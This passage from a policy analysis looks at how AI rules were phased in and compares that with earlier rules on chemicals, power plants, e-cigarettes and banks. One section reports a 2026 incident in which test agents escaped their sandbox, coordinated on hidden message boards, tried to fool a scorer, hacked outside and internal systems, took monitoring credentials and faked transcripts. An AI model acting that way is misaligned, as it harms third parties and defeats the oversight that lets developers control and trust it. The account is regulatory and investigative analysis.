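| Length of wait | Saved by preparing | Expected damage that enforcement would have prevented | Net benefit of waiting |
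|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | €100 million | €40 million | €60 million |
| 6 months | €200 million | €120 million | €80 million |
| 9 months | €300 million | €280 million | €20 million |
| 12 months | €400 million | €600 million | −€200 million |

Six months is the best of these waits. A full year is worse than no wait at all, and more than half of its risk comes in the last quarter. The numbers are invented, and longer task horizons do not prove that risk doubles every quarter. But if risk is rising at all quickly, the last few months of a waiting period, and any extension, add much more risk than the first few months.

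### What companies do before the date

An announced date also changes how companies behave before it arrives, and the best-documented effect is lobbying for an extension. In July 2025, a month before the general-purpose duties began, executives of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, published a letter asking for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission refused, and the general-purpose duties started on schedule. Four months later, it proposed postponing the high-risk duties. The Commission had a separate reason to postpone them, because the standards were missing, so it's unclear how much the companies' pressure contributed.

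Companies can also start complying before an announced date. Most of the leading American developers signed the code of practice about a year before the Commission could fine them. They had an incentive to sign. Christoph notes that the Commission promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more requests for information.

The idea that developers release models early to escape a rule is mostly conjecture so far. They had an incentive to do so in 2025, because older general-purpose models got extra time to comply. But OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days too late to qualify, so it evidently did not think the exemption was worth rescheduling a major launch. Sellers of hiring tools will have a stronger incentive before December 2027, because their exemption may never end.

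Companies may also put off preparing because they expect another extension. This is conjecture too, but waiting would be reasonable, since a firm that ignored the August 2026 deadline for high-risk systems lost nothing by it. If enough firms ignore the new deadline as well, their lack of preparation will become an argument for postponing the duties again.

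## Which AI systems arrived before their rules, 2023 to 2026

The table below gives the enforcement lag for six real models and events and for the hypothetical applicant-ranking product. The lag is negative where the rule was enforceable first. The California lag runs to 1 January 2026, when SB 53 began to apply, and assumes that each model took more than 10^26 operations to train. Lags of a month or more are in whole months.

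| System or event | Arrival | Duty meant for it in the EU | First day of EU enforcement | EU lag | California lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | Systemic-risk duties | 2 August 2027 | 29 months | 10 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Systemic-risk duties | 2 August 2027 | 26 months | 7 months |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | Systemic-risk duties | 2 August 2027 | 24 months | 5 months |
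| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Systemic-risk duties | 2 August 2026 | 3 months | −3 months |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Securing models and reporting incidents | 2 August 2026, if the duties apply | 22 days | −6 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Systemic-risk duties | 2 August 2026 | −1 month | −8 months |
| Applicant-ranking product | 2 March 2026 | High-risk duties | 2 December 2027, if ever | At least 21 months | Not covered |

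Maldonado notes that Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The 2023 executive order would have required xAI to report on it, but President Trump revoked the order four weeks before the model came out. The order had been issued early enough to cover Grok 3, so the gap exists only because he revoked it. The reporting duty no longer has an enforcement date, which leaves the lag between the model and the rule open-ended.

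The AI models' EU lags shrink mainly because the enforcement date stays fixed while developers keep releasing models. The three models from 2025 have the longest lags because they get the extra time allowed for older models. GPT-6 Astra came out a month after enforcement began, so a list of only the systems that arrived before their rules would leave it out and make phasing look worse than it is.

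### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious event in the table began with warnings that OpenAI did not act on. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* summarises the company's technical report. In late May 2026, an internal team noticed that models under test were getting out of their closed environment and onto the open internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to agents using an improvised message board, and the on-call staff decided that the test could continue. Citing OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, Küsters reports in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank cep, that OpenAI had removed one message board but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days.

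On 8 July, OpenAI started a new round of tests with tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never released. Each agent had to exploit a particular software flaw, but some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw was harmless. The agents with impossible tasks were usually the ones that started looking for a way to cheat.

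METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another found a shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them on often delegated parts of the work to others.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they expected the automated scorer to also check how they got those answers, so they looked for a way to fool it. On 11 July, the search led them to Hugging Face, and about 700 agents joined the attack. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked, although early accounts said they were stealing the answers. Agents joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their task. The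 attack was probably unnecessary even for cheating since, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never put that check in place.

According to The Next Web, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. They also attacked OpenAI's own systems, where they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert.

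Fortune (2026) reported that nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack, so nobody there stopped it. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later and disclosed it on 21 July.

OpenAI's report also describes a cause that predates the July tests. The company's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. In one case, an agent was supposed to recreate a program. It exploited a flaw to read the original, copied it and got credit for completing the task.

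METR took no payment for its investigation, but OpenAI set the period under review and could remove non-public information from the report. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. METR's counts are therefore approximate, though its account of how the agents organised themselves is based on a large record of the agents' messages.

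### The rules in force that July

SB 53 had applied for six months, so OpenAI had to follow its published safety framework and report critical safety incidents. It is less clear whether the break-in qualified as one. Under the law's definition, losing control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents faked transcripts during a test of hacking rather than honesty, so OpenAI arguably owed a report, but nobody has shown how much the episode raised the risk of catastrophe.

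The EU's systemic-risk duties also applied by then, but Küsters argues that the break-in probably falls outside them. The Act exempts testing before release, and the incident duties in Article 55 cover models already on the market. OpenAI has described the unreleased research model as the main driver of the attack. The Commission could more easily argue that the duties cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and which OpenAI had already given to a small group of partners.

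Even if the duties covered the break-in, the Commission's powers to investigate and impose fines did not begin until twelve days after OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI could also object that a fine for something it did in July would be retroactive.

Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's rapporteurs for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, Yicai reported. But Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI had informed them before going public, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They said Anthropic had done the same before announcing that its own models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Benifei may not have known about these briefings, but even with them the Commission knew only what the two companies had chosen to tell it.

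### What the authorities did next

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, covering cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, would not name the recipients. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some.

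In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. One question was whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act's exemption for testing prevents the Commission from pursuing the matter. On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss of control.

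Another incident tested the reporting duty. For two months, OpenAI agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, although its leadership had known for weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reported that the Commission had received an incident report but would not say when OpenAI sent it. The date matters because the Act requires a report "without undue delay". The voluntary code sets a five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches and a fifteen-day deadline for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody has demonstrated measurable harm from the wiki case, so it may have had no fixed deadline.

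American states relied on powers their attorneys general already had. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint demand by fifteen states for transparency and accountability. Alabama, a member of the coalition, went further and issued a subpoena. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced the subpoena on the same day that the AI Office sent its requests.

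California sued on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office had spent a year preparing to enforce the state's new AI laws. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported that the office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". But the lawsuit relies on two general statutes. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unfair, unlawful and deceptive business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, an 1872 provision that lets public authorities act against a public nuisance.

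Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, then tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company broke its own policies and misled the public about how closely it watched its tests. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

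Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It also said it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

The older statutes have advantages for a prosecutor. Bonta doesn't have to show that the break-in fits SB 53's definition of an incident, and he can ask for more than the $1 million that SB 53 allows for each violation. Section 17200 also covers practices that break other laws, so a breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case. But a law against nuisances gives developers little idea in advance of how secure a test environment has to be. The lawsuit also came four months after the attack, which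 is a drawback for the public.

### Would earlier enforcement have helped?

One way to test whether a rule came too late is to imagine that authorities could have enforced the same rule a year earlier. If the outcome would have changed, it came too late. If the rule still wouldn't have covered the system, the problem was the trigger that determines which systems it covers.

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a late rule. The Next Web reported that the EU sought access to the model for months before Anthropic agreed to share it in June 2026. Before Anthropic agreed, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. If those powers had started in August 2025, the Commission could have demanded access in April 2026 instead of waiting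 for Anthropic's agreement. Anthropic might have objected that it had given the model only to selected partners and had not put it on the EU market, but the risk of a fine for refusing would have given it a good reason to settle that argument quickly.

It is harder to say what the EU would have done with the extra weeks, but earlier access could have helped officials warn utilities and public institutions about weaknesses in their systems. Earlier access would not have made the model less capable, and Anthropic had already restricted who could use it.

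In the Hugging Face break-in, the rule's trigger seems to have been a bigger problem than its timing. The Commission's enforcement powers began 22 days after the attack did, but even if it had been able to enforce the same text from August 2025, it would have had no clear right to be told about an unreleased model escaping from a test. The threat of a fine might have made OpenAI more careful in general, but California had been able to enforce SB 53 since January, and that did not prevent the attack.

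Requiring developers to report any escape from a test environment within fifteen days, whether or not the model was on sale, might have done more. OpenAI noticed the first escapes in late May, so its report would have been due by mid-June, more than three weeks before the attack. With a five-day deadline, a report on the 27 June alert would have been due by 2 July, nine days before the attack.

That would have given a regulator little more than a chance to step in. OpenAI's staff had the same information and let the test continue, and the AI Office had few people to follow up a report. The stronger argument for such a duty is that staff who have to explain an escape to a regulator will probably think harder before continuing a test.

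Küsters wants the Commission to clarify, either through the code of practice and guidance or through a separate mechanism, how developers should report serious incidents in pre-market tests. He compares this with aviation, where independent investigators cover accidents on test flights as well as in certified operations. The comparison is good because the most demanding tests of an AI model also happen before release, when its developer knows least about how it will behave.

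Companies did not follow some rules that applied on time, such as the AI Act's duty to publish a summary of a model's training content. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini 3 line or Mistral's 3-series, all of which came out after the duty began. OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions, like those they gave for earlier models.

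The duty was not too difficult for small organisations to meet, though some of the industry's richest companies had not met it. Tech Policy Press published an assessment of five summaries that developers had released, mostly from the open-source community. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, and Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed.

On 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began and fines became possible, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that many more providers had published summaries. The lab found 39 and thought that another 20 models should have had one. If each summary covers one model, about two-thirds of the models had complied, at least formally.

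This is the best evidence in the record that enforcement dates matter, because the duty stayed the same while the Commission's powers changed. It doesn't prove that the powers caused the improvement, since companies also had another year to prepare. It also concerns a transparency duty that costs a company little. Securing a test environment costs much more, and a company can hide a weak environment more easily than a missing document.

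Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If it did, and those policies were part of its published framework, OpenAI was violating SB 53 when the state could already enforce it. SB 53 would then be another rule that a company did not follow, and neither its date nor its trigger would explain the failure.

### Voluntary safeguards and everyday harm

The long lags of the 2025 models overstate how dangerous the gap was. Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent have EU lags of about two years, but both had safeguards against biological misuse from the day of release. Earlier enforcement would have added outside checks on these existing safeguards.

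These examples are only somewhat reassuring, because they come from companies that acted without a legal duty, and such a duty matters most for companies that would not. Voluntary safeguards also tend to cover what a company sells. The safeguards on OpenAI's public products did not protect the research environment where the July break-in started.

The larger cost of delay may lie outside frontier models altogether. A rough comparison is possible with the invented figures from the earlier examples, in which a one-year wait costs €200 million in expected damage at a 1% chance of a €50 billion accident, and the hiring tool does about €67 million of harm during the postponement. If the high-risk duties would prevent 40% of that harm, the same share as for accidents, the postponement costs

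0.4 × €67 million ≈ €27 million

for each tool. Eight such tools would then outweigh the expected damage from the missing year of enforcement for advanced models. If the chance of an accident is 5%, it takes 38 tools.

Few hiring tools wrongly reject 10,000 people a year, so 38 is a substantial number. But the high-risk tier also covers credit scoring, school admissions, welfare decisions and much else. The comparison supports this view less if the accident could cost far more than €50 billion, or if its victims could never recover.

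Other laws already cover part of the everyday harm. European employers must obey discrimination and data protection law whichever software they use, so the postponement denies applicants only the additional protection the AI Act would have given them. Maldonado lists several American state laws, including Colorado's, that deal with discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data separately from the frontier laws. Prosecutors can also use general consumer law. PPC Land (2026) reported that Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT on 1 June, on ten counts that included deceptive trade practices and negligence.

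These laws mostly depend on somebody noticing the harm and complaining. Hugging Face could see that somebody had been inside its servers, and it told OpenAI within days. But an applicant a program wrongly ranks sixth gets the same letter as every other rejected applicant, so a record of known incidents will undercount this kind of harm.

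## Phased rules for chemicals, power plants, e-cigarettes and banks

The record on phased AI rules covers only about three years, which is too short to show the effects of an exemption over a generation. Legislators have phased in rules for other dangerous products since the 1970s, and economists have studied some of the results. Most of these products change far more slowly than AI, so the older cases are more useful for understanding how exemptions and thresholds work than for judging how long a delay is safe.

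### Chemicals already on sale

In 1976, Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over dangerous industrial chemicals. According to the EPA Alumni Association's history *Toxic Substances*, industry and environmental groups both opposed the bill, and it passed only after a long stalemate and several compromises.

A company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical, but companies could keep selling chemicals already on the market without a safety review. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in 1994 that the EPA's inventory held about 72,000 chemicals. About 62,000 of them were already in commerce when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, and the EPA had reviewed the other 10,000 or so as new.

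The EPA could order companies to test an old chemical only after demonstrating certain risks, as GAO explained in 2009. That is hard to do without the test results. The procedure was also slow. In 2013, GAO's *Chemical Regulation* estimated that a rule requiring tests could take three to five years to finalise, and that companies then needed another two years or more to run the tests.

GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) found that the EPA had complete test data for only six chemicals, fourteen years after the Toxic Substances Control Act passed. By 2006, according to GAO, the EPA had required testing of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals already on the market when its reviews began, and had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. One was asbestos, which the EPA tried to ban in 1989 after ten years of work. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, partly because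 the EPA had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome option.

New chemicals did not get a very thorough review either. Companies did not have to test them before notifying the EPA, so GAO concluded in 2005 that the reviews gave only limited assurance of safety. A manufacturer that replaced an old chemical with a new one was not necessarily choosing a safer one.

Congress fixed the worst of this in June 2016, forty years after the original act. The EPA can now order tests without first proving a risk, and it must decide on each new chemical before a company can sell it. It must also evaluate existing chemicals, with at least 20 high-priority evaluations under way at a time, each of which should take about three years. At that rate, evaluating the roughly 40,000 chemicals in commercial use would take about 6,000 years, though most probably don't need a full evaluation. In March 2024,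 the EPA banned the last type of asbestos still in use in the United States, and gave some factories up to twelve years to stop using it.

Frontier AI models are few enough that a regulator could look at all of them. TSCA is a closer match for the hiring tools that are exempt under the EU's AI Act, since there could be thousands of those and nobody has to collect data on how they perform. But if a law made officials prove a frontier model dangerous before they could demand access to test it, they would be in the EPA's old position.

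### REACH: tonnage, with an exception for carcinogens

European law similarly exempted about 100,000 substances on the market by September 1981 from the testing that new ones needed. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, ended this exemption from 2007 and moved the burden of providing safety data to industry. A company had to register each substance with this data by a deadline or stop selling it.

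The deadline depended mainly on how much of the substance each company made or imported in a year. The Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body, lists the stages:

| Deadline | Ordinary substances | Hazardous substances moved forward |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2010 | 1,000 tonnes or more | Carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxins from 1 tonne; substances very toxic to aquatic life from 100 tonnes |
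| 31 May 2013 | 100 tonnes or more | None |
| 31 May 2018 | 1 tonne or more | None |

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) says the stages were meant to keep the workload manageable for companies and authorities. Tonnage, like training compute, is easy to count but only loosely related to harm. A few tonnes of a potent carcinogen can be more dangerous than thousands of tonnes of a mild detergent ingredient.

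REACH dealt with this by adding a second trigger based on hazard. A company making five tonnes of a carcinogen a year had to register it by November 2010. Based on tonnage alone, the deadline would have been May 2018.

However, the hazard trigger only worked for dangers that were already known. It covered substances that met the EU's criteria for the two most serious categories of carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxins. Companies that sold small amounts of an untested substance could wait until 2018 to register it, even if it caused cancer. Even then, they might not have discovered the danger, because REACH requires fewer tests at low tonnages.

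Companies mostly met the deadlines but filed poor-quality dossiers. Instrument Business Outlook, a trade newsletter, reported that ECHA checked dossiers from the 2010 deadline and found 69% non-compliant. The share among all dossiers may have been lower, because the law required ECHA to check only 5% and let it pick ones that looked weak. Still, the 2010 dossiers covered the most hazardous and most widely used substances. The EU later raised the minimum share ECHA had to check to 20%.

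Companies also registered fewer substances than expected. The compliance firm 3E gives ECHA's total as 21,551 over the three stages, against a projection of 30,000. The projection may have been too high, and some companies probably stopped selling substances that weren't worth the cost of registering, so the shortfall isn't necessarily a sign of widespread evasion.

Of these cases, REACH most closely resembles the AI Act's combination of a compute threshold and a power to designate smaller models. The main difference is that a chemical company could look up its substance and work out its own deadline, while the developer of a small AI model has no systemic-risk duties until the Commission designates it. An AI law could follow REACH more closely by automatically covering any model that a recognised tester had found able to help with a weapon, along with models distilled from it. As under REACH,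 this would work only for dangers that someone had already found.

### Old power plants and the Clean Air Act

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set federal emission limits for new power plants but left existing ones mainly to the states. In 1977, Congress added New Source Review, which requires a permit and modern pollution controls before a company builds a plant. An existing plant can lose its exemption if its owner makes a major modification.

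Legislators expected the exempted old plants to wear out and close. *Grandfathering Coal* (2016), a panel discussion of a book by Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke, sets out their argument that the exemption instead discouraged utilities from updating old plants or building new ones.

Suppose, for example, that an old coal boiler costs $90 million a year to run, and a replacement would cost $80 million a year without pollution controls and $100 million with them. With no rules, the utility would replace the old boiler. If the law requires controls only on new boilers, the utility saves $10 million a year by keeping the old one. If the old boiler also needed controls, at $25 million a year, it would cost $115 million and the utility would replace it. A rule for new plants alone could therefore leave the air dirtier for a while than no rule would.

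In 1993, Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue estimated from data on 44 utilities that stricter rules for new plants had made the utilities' equipment about three years older on average. They did not find a clear effect on emissions.

In *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, Bushnell and Wolfram (2006) looked at whether utilities kept exempt plants longer or ran them harder. Their later paper, *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, focused on the threat of losing the exemption. They found some evidence that utilities spent less on plants when the risk of enforcement was higher, but no discernible effect on how the plants operated.

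The newest study, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), used a new dataset of state rules on sulphur dioxide. The federal exemption was worth more where state limits on old boilers were lax. The study found that the gap between the rules for old and new boilers made an exempt boiler less likely to retire. Revesz, a longtime critic of the exemption, co-wrote the paper, but the result agrees with the 1993 estimate.

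The exemption probably kept old plants running longer. How much extra pollution it caused is less certain, partly because fuel prices and electricity demand also affect when a utility closes a plant.

Congress took a different approach to acid rain in 1990, when it passed a cap on sulphur dioxide emissions from existing power plants. The cap applied to 263 of the dirtiest units from 1995 and to most of the rest from 2000. In the first year, the participating units emitted 5.3 million tons, about 40% less than the 8.7 million allowed. Congress could start with the worst polluters because it knew fairly accurately how much each plant emitted.

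Some evidence suggests that advance notice also helps. The productivity losses from the 1970 act were concentrated in plants built before 1963, when Congress passed an earlier air pollution law. That law had little practical force, but it signaled that stricter rules were coming, and utilities that built plants afterward seem to have planned for them.

Unlike the oldest coal plants, which were the dirtiest, the oldest AI models are usually the least capable, so an exemption for older models tends to spare the less capable ones. Old hiring tools, however, aren't necessarily less biased than new ones. The rule on major modifications resembles the AI Act's exemption for high-risk systems whose design does not change significantly. Bushnell and Wolfram's results suggest that some sellers will put off improvements to keep that exemption, though the effect on performance may be small.

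### The postponed review of e-cigarettes

A 2009 law required companies to get permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling new tobacco products. The FDA extended this requirement to e-cigarettes in August 2016, when thousands of e-cigarette products were already on sale. It gave their makers until August 2018 to apply, and planned to let the products stay on the market for up to a year after that while it reviewed the applications. It later postponed these dates by three months.

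In August 2017, the FDA postponed the application deadline for e-cigarettes to August 2022 and let products stay on sale for as long as the review took. It wanted to give companies time to prepare better applications and develop less harmful alternatives to cigarettes for adult smokers. The FDA did this through guidance, without the public consultation that a rule change requires.

Teenage use then rose sharply. The National Youth Tobacco Survey, a federal survey of school pupils, asks whether they have used an e-cigarette in the past 30 days:

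| Survey | High school pupils | Middle school pupils | Application deadline at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2017 | 11.7% | 3.3% | 2018 |
| Spring 2018 | 20.8% | 4.9% | August 2022 |
| Spring 2019 | 27.5% | 10.5% | August 2022, until the court ruling in May |

Health groups sued in March 2018 and won on 15 May 2019. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* issued that July by the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland restates the main finding that the FDA had broken the law by issuing the guidance without public notice and comment. Alabama Medicine's *Federal Judge Rules FDA Acted Illegally in Delaying Required Review of E-Cigarettes* reproduces a statement from the winning side, which quotes Judge Paul Grimm's criticism that the FDA had given manufacturers "a holiday from meeting the obligations of the law". According to the statement, Grimm also found that the delay had contributed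 to the rise in youth use.

The delay may well have contributed, but the surveys can't show this. The biggest jump among high school pupils came between the spring of 2017 and the spring of 2018, before even the earlier deadline, so no product would have left the market by then for lack of an application. A company that applied on time in 2018 could have kept selling through the 2019 survey while the FDA reviewed its product. The earlier deadline could have removed products from the market before that survey only if their makers had missed it or failed a quick review.

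The FDA's postponement could have indirectly affected teenage vaping. A company that expected the FDA to examine its marketing within a year might have been more careful about attracting teenagers, and investors might have put less money into the industry. But the FDA postponed the deadline nationwide, so there are no states without the postponement to compare. Juul, the most popular brand, had other advantages, including a small device that was easy to hide and a form of nicotine that was easier to inhale. The 2019 survey also switched from paper to electronic, which may have changed some answers.

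The later figures are another reason for caution. Use among high school pupils fell to 19.6% in early 2020, before companies had to apply. By then, Congress had raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21, Juul had withdrawn most of its flavours, and an outbreak of lung injuries had frightened many users.

In July 2019, the court gave manufacturers ten months to apply, then extended the deadline to September 2020 because of the pandemic. The FDA had published its final guidance on what an application should contain only in June 2019, so manufacturers could fairly complain that they'd had little to work from. They submitted applications for more than six million products. The FDA rejected Juul's application in 2022, suspended that decision, and authorised the product in July 2025, ten years after it went on sale.

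Of the five cases, e-cigarettes are the closest to AI in speed, since a product went from obscurity to mass use in about three years. The late guidance also resembles the EU's missing standards. But the court ruling has little bearing on whether the EU's postponement was lawful, because the EU's legislature passed the Digital Omnibus, while the FDA suspended a legal requirement on its own authority. The ruling is a more relevant precedent for an American agency that quietly decides not to apply an AI law.

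### A bank that outgrew its supervision

American banks face stricter rules as they get larger. In 2018, Congress raised the main threshold from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards to banks with at least $100 billion. In 2019, the Fed divided large banks into four categories, with lighter requirements for the smallest.

The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, from its April 2023 review, describes how Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion in assets between 2019 and 2021 without facing heightened standards. Its deposits came largely from technology companies, and most exceeded the federal insurance limit. On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold securities and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. Management expected another $100 billion in withdrawals on 10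 March, but regulators closed the bank first.

SVB moved to the Fed's large-bank supervisors in February 2021, but crossing the threshold only started another wait. The Federal Reserve compared the rules that applied with those that would have applied without the changes of 2018 and 2019:

| Requirement | Rules that applied | Earlier rules |
|---|---|---|
| First capital plan | April 2022 | April 2019 |
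| First supervisory stress test | 2024 | 2020 |
| Full liquidity requirement | None | SVB would have been about $14 billion short in February 2023 |

A stress test estimates how a bank would cope with a severe recession or market shock. SVB failed before its first stress test. The liquidity requirement makes a bank hold enough quickly sellable assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals in a crisis.

The transition periods are only part of the explanation. SVB was due to face a reduced liquidity requirement from late 2023. Applying it a year earlier would not have exposed the problem, because SVB would have passed with a ratio of about 102%. The full requirement would have exposed it, but the extra $14 billion SVB needed to meet that requirement would have covered only about a third of the first day's withdrawals. An earlier stress test might not have helped much either, since the Fed's scenarios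 at the time assumed that interest rates would fall, and SVB's losses came from rising rates. The Fed's review concludes that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank stronger.

The threshold also affected how supervisors behaved before SVB reached it. The Federal Reserve reports that senior officials worried about supervisors "pulling forward" the stricter standards to banks still below the threshold. As a result, the new team and its plans came after SVB moved between supervisory groups instead of before, and staff described a "cliff effect" from the move.

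Others argue that supervisors already had enough power. In a speech the Federal Reserve (2023) published that May, the speaker warned against creating more tools "because we failed to use the tools at our disposal". The Fed's own figures support this criticism. Supervisors sent SVB six findings about its liquidity management in November 2021, and all six were still open when the bank failed sixteen months later.

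Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor, also questioned the April review itself. Central Banking's *Fed’s Bowman questions Barr’s bank failures report* quotes her objection that the review was "the product of one board member" and that the other members had not reviewed it before publication. Bowman later became vice chair for supervision and hired the consulting firm Starling to conduct a new review.

*Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports the preliminary findings, which Bowman announced in September 2026. Supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, but examiners felt safer doing nothing than risking a mistake. Starling concluded that the relaxed rules had not caused the delays in supervision.

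The Fed has not published Starling's full report, which makes this conclusion hard to check. In June, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) had already published a letter from senators who questioned the firm's independence. They said the firm had close ties to Randal Quarles, who led the Fed's deregulation in 2019, and pointed out that several government reviews had identified that deregulation as a key contributor to the failure.

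Starling's finding concerns only how slowly supervisors acted. It doesn't change the dates in the regulations, which moved SVB's first stress test from 2020 to 2024. Both reviews can be right that supervisors knew about serious problems and did too little. Former Fed governor Daniel Tarullo (2026) observes that people seem to agree supervision failed but have not agreed on how to fix it.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) offers a lesson for AI laws that apply above a certain revenue or amount of training compute. Its assets doubled about every 15 months, while the compute used for leading models doubles about every six. A regulator that starts learning about a company only after it crosses a threshold will probably fall further behind in AI than the Federal Reserve did with SVB. One remedy is a lower threshold that triggers only reporting. If a developer's training compute grows fourfold each year,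 a reporting threshold of 2.5 × 10^25 operations would give the regulator about a year's notice before the developer reached 10^26.

### Which designs put the worst hazards first

| Rule | What determined the order | Treatment of the worst hazards |
|---|---|---|
| TSCA, 1976 | Whether the chemical was new | Exempt if already on sale, unless the EPA could justify action |
| REACH | Tonnage and known hazards | Known hazards first; unknown ones in small quantities last |
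| Clean Air Act, 1970 | When the plant was built | The dirtiest plants were largely exempt |
| Acid rain programme, 1990 | Measured emissions | Dirtiest units first |
| E-cigarette review | Whether the product was on sale by August 2016 | Popular products stayed on sale without review |
| Bank rules, 2019 | Size, followed by a transition period | A fast-growing bank got extra time |

Only REACH and the acid rain programme deliberately put the worst hazards first, which was possible because somebody had already measured them. The other rules used facts that were easier to establish, such as a product's age or a bank's size. Age was the worst guide to danger, because rules based on it exempted old products however harmful they were. Size was better, since the failure of a large bank does more damage, but it did not reflect SVB's unusual dependence on uninsured deposits.

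The cases also suggest that it matters who must produce the information. TSCA and the old European rules left existing chemicals alone until officials could gather enough evidence, and little happened for decades. REACH made companies submit data or leave the market. Much of the data was bad, but within eleven years the EU had information on more than 21,000 substances. By this measure, the AI Act's duties for advanced models are better designed than TSCA, because developers must test their own models and report the results.

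Phasing in obligations in a good order is of limited use if regulators don't check compliance and correct failures. ECHA received the most important chemical dossiers first and found serious gaps in most of those it examined. SVB's supervisors identified its liquidity problems but did not get them fixed. An AI regulator could likewise receive safety reports on time but fail to check them or act on the problems it finds.

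### How well-known failures bias the comparison

These cases are easy to find because something went wrong or people argued about them for years, so they overstate how often phasing fails. Suppose legislators phase in 100 safety rules and 10 come too late to prevent serious harm. A researcher who hears about nine of the 10 failures but only nine of the 90 successes will find a failure rate of 50%, when the true rate is 10%.

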